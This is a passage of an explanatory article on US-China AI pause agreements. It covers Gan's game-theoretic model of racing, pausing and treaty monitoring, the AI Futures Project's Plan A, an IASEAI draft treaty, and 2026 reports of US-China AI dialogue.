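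In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind, gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from copying and needs 12 months to catch up, so the leader can pause alone for up to a year. If the leader only slows down, it keeps its lead permanently only by moving at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone.

The chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race, 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for a year to do safety research, and 27 per cent if both do. A joint pause helps mainly because it can last longer, and a two-year joint pause reduces the chance to 7 per cent. These figures assume that the first country to finish the climb somehow ends the danger from both countries' models. If the follower's models stay dangerous until it finishes its own climb, the chance of catastrophe with a two-year joint pause is 79 per cent.

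A rule that reduces the risk from one developer's models can also increase the global risk. One ceiling on monthly risk lowers the risk from the leader's own models from 75 to 65 per cent. With a rival racing, it raises the global risk from 80 to 97 per cent, because the leader slows down late in scaling and the rival catches up when both have very dangerous models.

### Why an agreement has a clock

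During a joint pause, neither country's models improve, but both keep adding chips. A country that starts a secret programme later in the pause can therefore catch up faster, even though the visible gap has not changed. The other country has less time to find out and respond, so deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring:

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring, to each country |
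| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 |

The costs come from a game in which each country gets C = 2.5 if both pause and R = 1.0 if both race. A country that advances without an answer gets B = 3.2, and one that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6. Inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month. With a response window of w months, they find it in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw), and the other country then resumes racing. Cheating does not pay if

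C ≥ R + (B − R) × e^(−mw), or m ≥ ln[(B − R)/(C − R)]/w.

Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than it gains from the agreement, which is C − R = 1.5. Cooperation is therefore possible only if

ln[(B − R)/(C − R)]/w ≤ (C − R)/27.

With these numbers, w must be at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9, and the agreement then stops being worth its cost. Other terms change the date:

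| Terms | Cooperation can last until |
| --- | --- |
| Main example | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | Month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It cannot start |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer, so both countries gain more by staying in it. In Gan's illustration, the risk under cooperation falls from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which shortens the necessary window to 5.44 months.

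These dates show how long cheating stays unattractive, but it is possible throughout. The minimum monitoring would catch only about 32 per cent of secret programmes in time. Catching 90 per cent from the start would impose a loss of about 5.2 on each country, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it.

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring cost for illustration. The example assumes that the leader's cheating has a fixed 12-month window, that a country can restart instantly, and that inspectors never make a false accusation. It also counts being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat, although the leader would still reach the final level first in the same scenario. Even with enough monitoring, both countries may race simply because each expects the other to.

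The result changes if governments believe the danger is as great as the scenario assumes. A race is then so deadly that the leader would rather keep waiting than resume in response to a rival's secret advance, so its threat to resume deters nobody. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4. If a full-speed climb carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75 per cent, the agreement benefits each country too little to justify monitoring beyond the first few days.

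The dates are therefore not forecasts, but the clock depends on fewer assumptions. It runs because the pause holds capability fixed while letting compute grow, so a treaty that also capped the number of chips would slow it.

### Plan A and an earlier halt

In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

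A five-year pause is nearly twice as long as the longest in Gan's examples, so Plan A would need cheaper monitoring, shared safety research or tight limits on chips. Plan A also puts the pause at the end of the scaling that Gan models, after most of the danger in that scenario, so much would depend on how carefully the two countries had moved between 2029 and 2035. They might not have until 2029 to agree, because AI research is already being automated so quickly.

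A draft treaty published with the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI, would halt progress towards superintelligence much earlier and keep the halt in place until people could build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs, tracked chips and banned some kinds of research. The proposal includes steps governments could take now, before a full treaty is ready.

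The treaty's supporters accept that it would mean giving up useful AI, cost investors money, create some openings for authoritarian control and end the American lead. They also accept that inspections could leak secrets, a risk that Gan's model leaves out. Losing the lead could make the treaty harder to keep, because in Gan's model closely matched rivals have less time to answer a secret advance. However, limits on chips and research would also slow a rival that cheated.

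### What the United States and China have agreed

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) considers a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but sees an opening for cooperation on the worst risks.

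At a summit in Washington that week, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives China's matching account. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to report. If the two governments settled that, they could use the channel for the third step in coordinated pausing, telling a rival about a danger, but it would not oblige the rival to stop.

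The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

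As of early December 2026, the two countries have announced no limit on training, no count of chips and no inspections. But Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern.

Washington is tightening its restrictions on Chinese companies, and Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking an agreement. In Gan's model, slowing the follower gives a paused leader more time but can also end cooperation sooner. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity gives the leader another 1.3 months before the follower catches up, and halving the rate of copying gives it another 2.9. But a follower that expects to do badly in a race has less to gain from an agreement that freezes its position. If the leader could expect 55 per cent of the control after a race instead of half, cooperation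 would end at month 10.8 instead of 18.9.
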